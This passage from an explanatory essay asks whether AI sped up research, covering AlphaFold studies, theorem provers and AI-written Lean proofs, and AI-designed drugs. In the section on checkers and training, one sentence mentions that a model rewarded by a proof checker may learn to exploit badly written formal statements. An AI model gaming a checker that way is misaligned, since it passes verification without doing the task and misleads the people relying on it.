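The third reason is selection, which matching on past records can't fully remove. A biologist who is about to finish a new structure has more reason to cite AlphaFold than one who has moved on to teaching or a different topic. The citation may therefore mark the start of a productive project that AlphaFold didn't cause. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that users may be more innovative or have more resources, and even after matching, the laboratories that used AlphaFold had higher average submissions.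 Their best reply is that people who took up other prominent new methods showed little or no increase. This makes it less likely that keen adopters of any new method would have done equally well. But the timing of citations could still explain the difference, because a biologist working on a new structure has more reason to cite AlphaFold than most other methods.

The commissioned study found that individual users published only 2.5% more papers, which is close to what the other studies found. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists as a group with other life scientists, which avoids deciding who counts as a user. The structural biologists' overall number of publications didn't change, although citations to their new projects rose by 10%.

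Yu also found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as their less-cited peers to use AlphaFold successfully, and that the citation gap between the two groups widened. This fits the worry about selection. The finding about the gap may not be very stable, though, because Ampudia Vicente and Richardson describe a 2024 version of Yu's study that found the gap had narrowed.

### Do experimenters now explore more, or less?

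AlphaFold might encourage experimenters to try unfamiliar proteins by making the work less risky, but it might also discourage them, because a prediction already supplies much of what a first experimental structure would have shown. Studies of the same archive have reached different conclusions about which effect is stronger.

Sun and colleagues favour the first. They called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same family of similar sequences more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures in the average project had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in families where its predictions had high confidence scores.

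The 4.4-point estimate assumes that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line. A falling share has to level off eventually, so some of the halt might have happened without AlphaFold. Sun and colleagues found no such turn in papers that didn't cite AlphaFold, which suggests that AlphaFold played a part. But researchers who cited it chose their own projects, so their papers may have differed for other reasons.

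Mohnen and Gans reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured what share of each protein AlphaFold predicts with a confidence of at least 70, then tested whether well-predicted proteins attracted more experiments after 2021, controlling for length, earlier research and several other traits. For a protein that AlphaFold covers completely, compared with one it doesn't cover at all, total deposits rose by 41%, and deposits for proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. The number of first structures did not rise, and the newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of proteins already in the archive.

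The 41% is again a difference between proteins, so it is consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total. Very few proteins have no confident coverage, and average coverage is 87%. The difference in total deposits between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins was 14%. The result also depends heavily on the adjustments. In the raw data, deposits rose most for the proteins that AlphaFold covers worst, which Mohnen and Gans attribute to the spread of cryo-electron microscopy to large proteins and those embedded in membranes.

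They estimated that first structures fell by 31%, but they warn against attributing all of that to AlphaFold. When they repeated the estimate as if AlphaFold had appeared in 2016, they also found a decline, so part of the fall had begun before AlphaFold was released.

Differences in the samples explain some of the disagreement. Mohnen and Gans followed a fixed list of proteins that were in Swiss-Prot before 2017, while Sun and colleagues counted everything in the archive, including proteins catalogued later. The two studies also measure different things. The novel share of all projects can stay constant while, within a fixed list, research shifts from well-predicted proteins toward badly predicted ones. But the studies still conflict on whether confident predictions draw experimenters to new proteins, and neither has settled the question.

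Qian (2026), whose working paper Hill and Stein summarise, found that structural biologists moved away from proteins with average confidence scores above 90, especially those that few other researchers needed, as one would expect if very good predictions replace experiments. This shift is larger than the one-point drop in Hill and Stein's overall average because Qian compared proteins within narrow classes, and shifts within classes can almost disappear in the average for the whole archive.

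### Did AlphaFold save hundreds of millions of years?

A popular claim is that AlphaFold has saved hundreds of millions of years of research. Determining a protein structure experimentally can take a year or more and cost about $100,000, and the AlphaFold database has over 200 million predictions. Simple multiplication gives at least 200 million years of work, or $20 trillion.

Nobody would have done that work. Researchers have solved the structures of about 130,000 different proteins since the early 1970s, or roughly 2,600 a year, and at that pace 200 million would take about 77,000 years. Most of the proteins in the database attract no interest. Even in Swiss-Prot, which selects the important ones, only 14% had a new paper between 2017 and 2024, not counting papers about their structure. The claim rests on the same mistake as the roadmap's $342 million organiser chip.

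A better estimate starts from the number of structures that experimenters would have solved without AlphaFold. Before its release, they solved a first structure for roughly 1,000 of the 508,000 unsolved proteins in Mohnen and Gans's sample each year, or about 0.2%. Suppose that predictions had made all those experiments unnecessary and that each would have taken one person three years. The predictions would then have saved 3,000 person-years of work annually, or 15,000 over five years. Proteins outside the sample would add to this, but the popular figure is more than ten thousand times larger.

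Even 15,000 is too high for this kind of saving, because experimenters kept solving structures. Most of AlphaFold's benefit must come from making structures easier to solve and from ideas like the one about Tmem81. Years of laboratory work are a poor measure of what such ideas are worth. Without the prediction, Pauli's group might have found the sperm proteins later, by another route, or never, and the value of the discovery has little to do with how much work it would have taken to solve Tmem81's structure experimentally.

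### Later systems and the data they learn from

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts the structures that proteins form with DNA, drugs, ions and other molecules. These structures are closer to the ones experimenters now spend most of their time on, so AlphaFold 3 could replace more experiments than AlphaFold 2 did. Hill and Stein's count of deposits ends before AlphaFold 3 could have had much effect, and their data on papers and drug tests stop at the end of 2024.

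There are some early signs of applied use of AlphaFold 2, but they fall well short of new medicines. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that patents cited the work of AlphaFold's users more often than that of comparable scientists, by 23% for individual researchers and 34% for laboratories. Clinical papers did not cite either group of users significantly more. Patent citations are also weak evidence of drug candidates, because patents cite a lot of background science.

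AlphaFold has its own feedback loop. Experimental structures train the program, its predictions influence which experiments people do next, and the results can train its successors. Mohnen and Gans found that well-predicted proteins gained more structures with new shapes and bound molecules, which is the information a system like AlphaFold 3 needs. But these proteins contributed fewer first structures from a sequence family and fewer folds unlike anything in the archive. If that pattern is real, later systems will have richer data on familiar proteins and less data on unfamiliar ones than they otherwise would. Mohnen and Gans don't estimate whether this will make the next generation more or less accurate. They point out that a laboratory has little reason to consider this when choosing its next protein, since it gets hardly any of the benefit when its structure improves someone else's model.

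## Did automated theorem provers speed up mathematics?

For most of their history, automated theorem provers hardly changed mathematics. Jeremy Avigad, who had used the technology for more than twenty years, wrote in *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics* (2024) that it had had "almost no impact on mathematics to date". Since then, computers have produced proofs of some open conjectures. Older proof-checking software helped, but general language models contributed more.

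### How a prover searches

An automated theorem prover searches for a proof of a given statement without human help. One of the earliest, which Martin Davis ran in 1954, proved that the sum of two even numbers is even.

Many later provers work with clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. To prove a statement, the program assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the goal is to prove that 12 is even:

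1. Either x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even.
2. 12 is a multiple of 4.
3. 12 is not even (the assumption to refute).

A rule called resolution takes two clauses that contain opposite statements, cancels those statements and keeps the rest. With x = 12, lines 1 and 2 give "12 is even". This contradicts line 3, so the proof is complete. For equations, provers also use rewriting, which replaces one side of an equation with the other. For example, the rule x + 0 = x turns (a + 0) + b into a + b.

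A prover can't reliably tell in advance which combinations of clauses will be useful. Suppose it starts with 10 clauses and every pair yields one new clause. It has 55 clauses after one round, 1,495 after two, about 1.1 million after three, and over 600 billion after four. Real provers discard duplicates and try promising clauses first, which delays this growth but doesn't prevent it. If no proof exists, the search may go on forever.

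A satisfiability (SAT) solver answers a more limited kind of question. It takes a finite number of yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, and either finds values that meet all the conditions or shows that none exist. For example, can the numbers 1 to 5 be coloured red or blue so that x + y = z never holds for numbers of one colour? If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4. That makes 3 blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red (1 + 4) or blue (2 + 3), so the answer is no. There are finitely many colourings to rule out, so a solver always finishes in principle.

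With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or another program writes the proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) begins the history of these systems with Automath in 1967.

### What provers and solvers achieved

The best-known success of a classical prover is the Robbins conjecture, which the logician Alfred Tarski had tried and failed to prove. It says that three equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of the terms in a sum don't matter. The third, in which n stands for "not", is:

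n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture. Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics* (2004) reports that the run took eight days and 30 megabytes of memory. The proof was 15 lines long, so people could check it by hand. The job ran in the background, and nobody noticed it had finished until a day later.

The eight days don't include the human work. TPTP's *Solution of the Robbins Problem* notes that McCune built on work by Steve Winker. Mathematicians had already shown that it was enough to derive one other equation, n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x, which gave EQP a precise target. McCune also had to write the prover.

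The result reached the front page of the *New York Times*, but few others like it followed. Beeson put the number of theorems first proved by a computer at under 100. He also thought that a 500-page computer proof of a famous open question was "not imminent".

SAT solvers did somewhat better. The colouring puzzle above comes from Issai Schur's 1912 theorem that, for any number of colours, a colouring must eventually fail. With two colours, the last number that works is 4. With four, it is 44, which Golomb and Baumert computed in 1965. Marijn Heule used a SAT solver to find the answer for five colours, 160, in 2017. To show that 161 fails, he had to rule out more than 10^112 colourings, which was possible only because each deduction eliminates a huge number of them at once. Solvers also settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, the two-colour version of the puzzle for a² + b² = c²,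 by showing that, again, no colouring of all the positive integers works.

Heule and Manfred Scheucher later used a solver to show that any 30 points, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. 29 points are not always enough. A solver's answer can be wrong if the problem was translated incorrectly into yes-or-no variables, and people can easily make mistakes in that step. A group that included Heule therefore verified the translation for the hexagon problem in Lean.

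### Provers inside proof assistants

Formalising a proof means writing it out in enough detail for a proof assistant to check. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) gives the example of the Kepler conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser on average than a grocer's stack of oranges. Formalising a proof takes a lot of work because mathematicians leave out many steps they consider obvious.

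"Hammers" are tools that try to fill in steps in a formal proof by calling automated provers. When a user of the proof assistant Isabelle gets stuck, its hammer, Sledgehammer, picks a couple of hundred possibly relevant theorems from the library and sends them with the problem to several outside provers. If one of them succeeds, Sledgehammer uses the result to rebuild the proof inside Isabelle, so nobody has to trust the outside program.

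To test how far this could go, Avigad wrote only a sketch of each proof, left the details to Sledgehammer and one other automatic tool, and refined the sketch wherever they failed. He proved three theorems this way, including the intermediate value theorem and the fact that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The tools did poorly on sums over finite sets and on sets defined by a property. He chose the theorems himself and called the data "not very rigorous", so the test is weak evidence of the success rate on other problems.

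Simpler automation saved a good deal of work. When Avigad and his students formalised the prime number theorem in 2004, the last file had 4,000 lines and called Isabelle's three main automatic tools 1,033 times, about once every four lines. But when he surveyed colleagues for a talk in 2019, most of those he considered the best at formalising used very little automation. He thought this was because users always have to prove some steps by hand, which requires learning the library thoroughly, and once they have learned it they no longer need much help. Georges Gonthier, who led the formalisation of a major theorem about finite groups, avoided nearly all automation because he doubted it would work on a large project.

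### Why mathematicians hardly noticed

Few problems that mathematicians care about have the form that a classical prover needs. EQP, for example, started from three equations and tried to derive a fourth. Algebraists mostly want to classify structures, explain how they are built from simpler ones, or define new ones that make old results easier to understand. Few algebraists had heard of the Robbins conjecture. Avigad reports that most mathematicians considered such results "little more than recreational curiosities", and that many also dismissed finite problems like Schur's.

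Formalising was too slow to help with everyday research. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that he had received £1 million for a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. For the formal proof, Buzzard promised only to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s. He also promised additions to Lean's library and a guide to the proof for human readers.

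People also still had to decide what was worth proving and find the right definitions. If a mathematician spends 5% of the working week on steps that a prover can handle, a perfect prover makes them only about 1.05 times as productive.

The same technology was much more successful in industry. Avigad says it has had a significant impact on checking hardware and software, and Amazon Web Services uses a program by one of his students to check the output of SAT solvers. Another example is IBM's program for proving that a chip's gates match its description. Mistakes in chips are expensive, and an engineer checking for them already has an exact statement to prove, usually a finite one, and doesn't need the proof to be interesting.

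Avigad's judgement is about mathematicians' practice and isn't based on a measurement of output. Still, he had good reason to notice any effect. He was optimistic about the future, partly because he expected machine learning and formal methods to make up for each other's weaknesses.

### Language models start writing formal proofs

That combination improved very quickly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, cites a December 2025 interview in which the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said he saw AI mostly as a help with writing and transcribing. By August 2026, he found the leading models better than himself at some tasks.

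A language model can write a proof in Lean, read the errors Lean reports, and revise the code until it compiles. It can also read the literature, suggest a strategy and explain the result in English, so it is a general system that uses a narrow tool.

Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes how this changed the work of an ordinary researcher. He took about 10 hours of classes in Lean in autumn 2025 and believes he was probably the worst student. In February 2026 a co-author suggested using language models to formalise their papers, and within a month they had formalised two. The early code was extremely poor, but it improved a lot over the next nine months. Taylor now formalises parts of a long proof while still working on it, so he can take bigger risks with the rest. More than a dozen others in his field have also verified papers. These results come from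 enthusiasts, and Taylor doesn't report how many hours they spent.

Fermat's Last Theorem allows a more direct comparison. Anthropic released a complete Lean proof in September 2026. According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude worked largely autonomously and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in November.

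| Project | Workers | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzard's Fermat project | People, with a £1 million grant | 5 years planned | Reduction to results from the 1980s, plus library work and a guide |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | One researcher and dozens of agents | 11 days | Full proof, 13.4 million lines |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 1,000 agents | 28.7 hours | Full proof, about 1.9 million lines |
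| Taylor and a co-author | Two mathematicians with language models | Under a month | Two research papers |

The November run was about nine times as fast as the one in September. But the agents produced a third as much text, so a large part of the gain probably came from having more of them work at once. Anthropic also gave them a head start of 59 intermediate statements to aim for and 47 lemmas that the earlier run had proved. Buzzard's project isn't directly comparable either, since he is formalising a more modern proof in a form that other people can use. He wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million.

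The gain for mathematics was much smaller than the gain in speed. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure the proof was right, and he wrote that the formalisation "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically. He was impressed that machines could now formalise thousands of pages of literature in days, which should make refereeing much less painful.

### From known theorems to open problems

General models were also solving unpublished research problems. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, singles out a fairly careful test, First Proof. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online, and experts refereed the answers of four AI systems. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an essentially correct answer, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

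On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Most of the rest of the 372 were special cases.

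Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost about 17 times that, or $1,700 to $17,000. This is still little compared with a year's salary for a mathematician, who might spend that long on such a problem. These figures exclude the cost of developing the model and the work of the people who first posed the problems.

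Leech and colleagues put the share of these results with a complete Lean proof at 42%. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Buzzard warns in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that even the papers with code need a closer look. In about 38 of 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper is about a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

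A small slip in a formal statement can change its meaning. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For more advanced theorems, the statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, but the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

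### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. If true, it would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value, and thousands of published results assume it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that it consisted of 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, which Alpöge chose not to publish. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, 500 times the length Beeson had considered a distant prospect.

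The next day, people who develop Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed four things:

- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand, is correct.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people had found independently.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two separate comparison programs.
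- Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

The last test mattered because Lean had recently had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes, while a referee who read 50 pages of the prose version every working day would need about 20 years.

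People disagree about how much Alpöge contributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with the decisive step, a way to imitate for whole numbers a technique that had worked for a related problem about curves. His timeline covers only six weeks and starts with a result that OpenAI had released on 6 October. He says he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

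In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's letter is good evidence that he chose the direction and that this helped. It doesn't show that Claude would have failed without him, since testing that would take a separate attempt without his ideas. He also did very little of the detailed proving.

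Human contributions are harder to trace in another famous result of 2026. OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, have solutions that become infinite in finite time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say the result seems to be in little doubt because it came with a Lean proof, though the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. They also report anger among mathematicians over how OpenAI obtained the result and whether it properly credited other people's ideas.

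### How much credit does the checker deserve?

By 2026, proof assistants had existed for almost sixty years and provers for even longer, but for nearly all of that time they had little effect on how fast mathematicians solved open problems. The pace changed within about a year of general models becoming good enough to write research-level proofs. The models can also work without a checker. Experts refereed the First Proof answers by hand, and more than half of OpenAI's October results had no complete Lean proof. Together, these facts are strong evidence that the speedup depended on general models.

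But a correct proof is of little use if nobody can tell that it is correct. Without Lean, Alpöge would have had a 250,000-page argument that he didn't fully understand, and mathematicians would have had good reason to ignore it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes trust in mathematics as migrating "from the referee to the Lean compiler". The checker complements the model. It added little for Fermat's Last Theorem, which hardly anyone doubted, but it became much more valuable once there were long, hard and doubtful proofs to check.

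Some of the credit belongs to the people who built Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of carefully edited code. Alpöge's proof builds directly on Mathlib, and the certification took a day in large part because Mathlib has a trusted definition of the hypothesis.

A checker can also help train a model. If a model attempts the same theorem a thousand times, Lean can pick out the attempts that work, and the developer can reward the model for those without paying a mathematician to grade them. This probably helps, although a model may also learn to exploit a badly written statement. It is hard to say how much of the recent progress came from such training rather than from broader abilities such as programming. Taylor and his co-author had guessed that AI would be good at coding before it was good at proving theorems, which suggests some of the skill at writing Lean came from outside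 this training.

Tao divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to understand and accept it, and working it into the subject's standard theory. AI and proof assistants have sped up the first two. Tao expects proofs to pile up at the later stages, which depend on human attention, and some already have. A website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

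Code that passes the checker can also be useless to other mathematicians. A group of mathematicians had been formalising results on packing spheres in higher dimensions when, in February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete the formalisation. Avigad and colleagues report that the group tried to clean up Math, Inc.'s code, then decided it was easier to throw it away and write their own, with a lot of help from AI.

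AI may speed up the later stages as well. Five days after Alpöge released his proof, a version appeared with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked it and has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the guide had 265 pages but still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove.

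## What do drug discovery and science as a whole show?

A computer can check some formal proofs in minutes, but it takes years to find out whether a drug helps patients. Drug companies have used powerful narrow tools for decades, and their final product, new drugs, is fairly easy to count. By that count, their research became far less efficient between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools improved enormously.

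### Better tools, costlier drugs

To develop a drug, a company usually picks a protein that seems to matter in a disease, tests many compounds against it, improves the best ones and tries them in cells and animals. Compounds that do well go into trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests how well it works in many more patients.

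From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research halved about every nine years. In an essay for the OECD, drug industry analyst Jack Scannell puts the total fall at roughly a hundredfold. He and three colleagues had named the trend "Eroom's law" in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards because the trend is the reverse of Moore's law.

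Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, contrast this decline with a list of improvements from the 2012 article:

| What improved | By how much | Over what period |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules made per chemist per year | about 800-fold | 1980s and 1990s |
| Speed of DNA sequencing | over a billionfold | since the 1970s |
| Working hours needed to calculate a protein structure from X-ray data | at least 1,000-fold fewer | 50 years |
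| Protein structures in databases | 300-fold more | 25 years |
| Cost of testing compounds against a protein | tenfold lower | since the mid-1990s |

These are all cases of faster tasks or more data, and not all come from software. As in semiconductors, the tools may have helped even though research productivity fell.

Most of the cost of a new drug comes from the candidates that fail. Suppose it costs $100 million to put one candidate through trials and one in ten succeeds. Each approved drug then costs $1 billion in trials. If the success rate drops to one in twenty, that cost doubles to $2 billion, and making laboratory screening free would save only what the screening had cost. Candidates did become more likely to fail in trials than they had been in the 1970s.

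The 2012 article proposed four causes. New drugs have to beat the ones doctors already prescribe, many of which are now cheap. This is called the "better than the Beatles" problem, because new bands would struggle if everyone could have the Beatles' records for free and never got bored of them. Regulators tighten their rules after each safety scandal and rarely loosen them. Companies hired more people and started more projects when profits were high, without checking carefully whether this produced more drugs. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a compound's chances of success in patients.

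Another common explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that this is close to circular, because people tend to judge how easy a drug was to find by how little it cost to find.

The decline in efficiency stopped around 2010, as Scannell and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* in 2020. Scannell and Bosley, who noticed a rise in approvals from about 2012, thought that researchers had become better at predicting which drugs would work for particular types of cancer and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes. This may be a real improvement, but the efficiency measure gives a drug for a few thousand patients the same weight as one for millions.

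### A better test can be worth more than a bigger screen

Scannell and Bosley built a model to find out how such large gains in speed could fail to produce more drugs. Its central quantity is predictive validity, or how closely a test's ranking of drug candidates matches their ranking by eventual results in patients. They measure it as a correlation, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

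In the model, each candidate has a laboratory score Y and a clinical score R. Both follow a bell curve, and their correlation is ρ. The company takes forward every candidate that scores at least y in the laboratory, and a candidate works in patients if its clinical score is at least r. The share of chosen candidates that work is

P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

Screening more compounds lets the company set a higher threshold, y, for taking one forward. If it tests 10,000 compounds for each one it takes forward, for example, it can set y so that only the best in 10,000 passes.

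In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of all candidates would work in patients, and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test at a correlation of 0.9, a company must screen 14 candidates for each one it finds that would work. Out of 140 candidates, 14 would work, and the test passes 10 of those along with 4 that wouldn't.

If the company has only weaker tests, it might use several in a row. With two tests at a correlation of 0.7, it has to screen 33 candidates to find one good drug, so the same 140 candidates yield about four. With three tests at 0.6, it has to screen 70, and the 140 yield two. Each additional test removes some bad candidates, but also some good ones. With the single strong test, the company finds more good drugs, and a larger share of the candidates that pass are good.

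The same formula shows the benefit of extra screening. The table gives the share of chosen candidates that would work in patients, assuming that one in 100 of all candidates would.

| Correlation with results in patients | Best of 1,000 chosen | Best of 10,000 chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

Raising the test's correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many compounds. In the first column, it cuts the candidates the company must put through trials for each success from about seven to just over four. With a correlation of 0.1, screening ten times as many compounds hardly helps. Scannell and Bosley found that raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than a tenfold increase in screening over much of the range they examined. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1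 too small to notice.

They suggest that this explains much of Eroom's law. When a laboratory or animal test predicts well, researchers use it to find good drugs, and then have little reason to keep working on that disease. Bacterial infections are a plausible example, because a compound that kills bacteria in a mouse will often do so in a person. Researchers then move on to diseases with poor tests, such as Alzheimer's, so the average validity of the tests in use would fall even as each test became faster and cheaper. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors often tried new compounds directly on patients. This was slow, and often badly designed by modern standards, but the results came from the patients the drugs were meant for.

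The model shows that a small loss of validity could cancel a large gain in speed, but not that this happened. Nobody has measured how validity changed over the decades, and doing so would be very hard, because researchers can't give patients thousands of mostly useless compounds to see how well a test predicted the results. Scannell and Bosley concede that estimates of validity will be educated guesses at best. Companies can easily measure how many compounds they screen, which may be one reason they invested so much in screening.

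### AI-designed drugs in trials

If this account is right, software that designs better molecules should help most with problems in the molecule itself, such as toxicity. It should help less when the company has targeted the wrong protein. The early trial results roughly fit this pattern.

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that 75 AI-discovered molecules had entered trials since 2015, and 67 of them were still in trials in 2023. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 24 had completed phase I by the end of that year, and 21 of those had succeeded. That is a success rate of 88%, compared with historical rates of 40% to 65%. In phase II, about 40% succeeded, which is close to the historical average.

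*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what the two phases test. AI seems to have improved how the molecules behave in the body, but has not yet made it much easier to predict whether acting on the chosen protein will help patients.

If both rates hold, 35% of AI-designed molecules would pass the first two phases, compared with 16% to 26% of other molecules, assuming that 40% of the others that pass phase I also pass phase II. AI-designed molecules would then succeed 1.3 to 2.2 times as often, which is a useful but uncertain gain. The sample had only 24 molecules, so their true phase I success rate could plausibly be from 68% to 97%. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also cites the objection that most AI companies work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation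 Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied many of the results themselves.

The best-known success is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose the target protein and design the molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that the work before trials took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years. In a phase IIa trial with 71 patients in China, the drug was well tolerated and lung function improved more at higher doses. This is encouraging, but the trial was far too small to establish that the drug works.

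Saving three years before trials is valuable, but trials take much longer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives an average of 10.8 years for the three trial phases for cancer drugs. If the earlier work takes 4.5 years and AI cuts it to 1.5, the total falls from 15.3 years to 12.3, which makes development about 1.24 times as fast.

Other candidates have done worse. *AI in Drug Discovery*, another 2026 review, reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that Exscientia stopped one of its programmes after a competitor's data suggested that the approach wouldn't work well. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that the developers of DSP-1181 dropped it after phase I even though it appeared safe. Many conventional drugs fail too, so a few failures are weak evidence about whether AI helps. Larger phase II and phase III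 trials would be much more informative. AlphaFold's predictions had no clear effect on early drug research, so they don't settle the question either.

### Computer networks and research software

Studies that cover many fields avoid the peculiarities of drug development, but they usually have to count papers instead of discoveries.

Some of the best evidence comes from BITNET, a network that American universities began joining in 1981 and used mainly for email and sending files. Because universities joined at different times, economists could compare those that had joined with those that hadn't yet. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) studied papers in seven leading engineering journals and found that researchers at connected universities collaborated more. Middle-ranked universities gained the most, largely by working more with top-ranked ones. Leading journals publish a limited number of papers,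 however, so the study is better evidence of who wrote them than of whether engineering advanced faster.

Ding, Levin and colleagues (2010) followed 3,114 life scientists at 314 American institutions over 25 years. Scientists published more once their campus had BITNET, and women and scientists outside elite institutions benefited more than others. But universities chose when to connect, and those that did so early may have been improving in other ways too. The researchers also couldn't tell which scientists used the network.

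In 2014 the UK's Software Sustainability Institute surveyed researchers at 15 leading British universities. Of the 417 who replied, 92% used research software, and 69% said their work would not be practical without it. Only about 3% of the 15,000 researchers invited replied, and they were probably more interested in software than most. Even an accurate figure wouldn't measure how much software speeds up research, because the 69% includes both researchers whose entire field exists because of computers and researchers who would be stuck without a statistics package.

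### Scientists who use AI publish more

The largest study of AI across the sciences is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model used titles and abstracts to identify about 311,000 papers (0.75%) that used AI. Human experts checked a sample and mostly agreed with the model's classifications. Most of the period came before large language models, so the study is largely about narrow machine-learning tools, such as programs that classify images.

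Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Hao and colleagues also fitted a model to scientists' careers and estimated that AI users began leading their own projects 1.37 years earlier.

These numbers do not show that AI tripled anyone's output, because Hao and colleagues count anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user, and people who write more papers have more chances to qualify. Suppose AI had no effect on output and every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using it. A scientist with 5 papers would have about a 4% chance of counting as a user, and one with 50 papers would have a 31% chance. Users would still have more papers on average than non-users.

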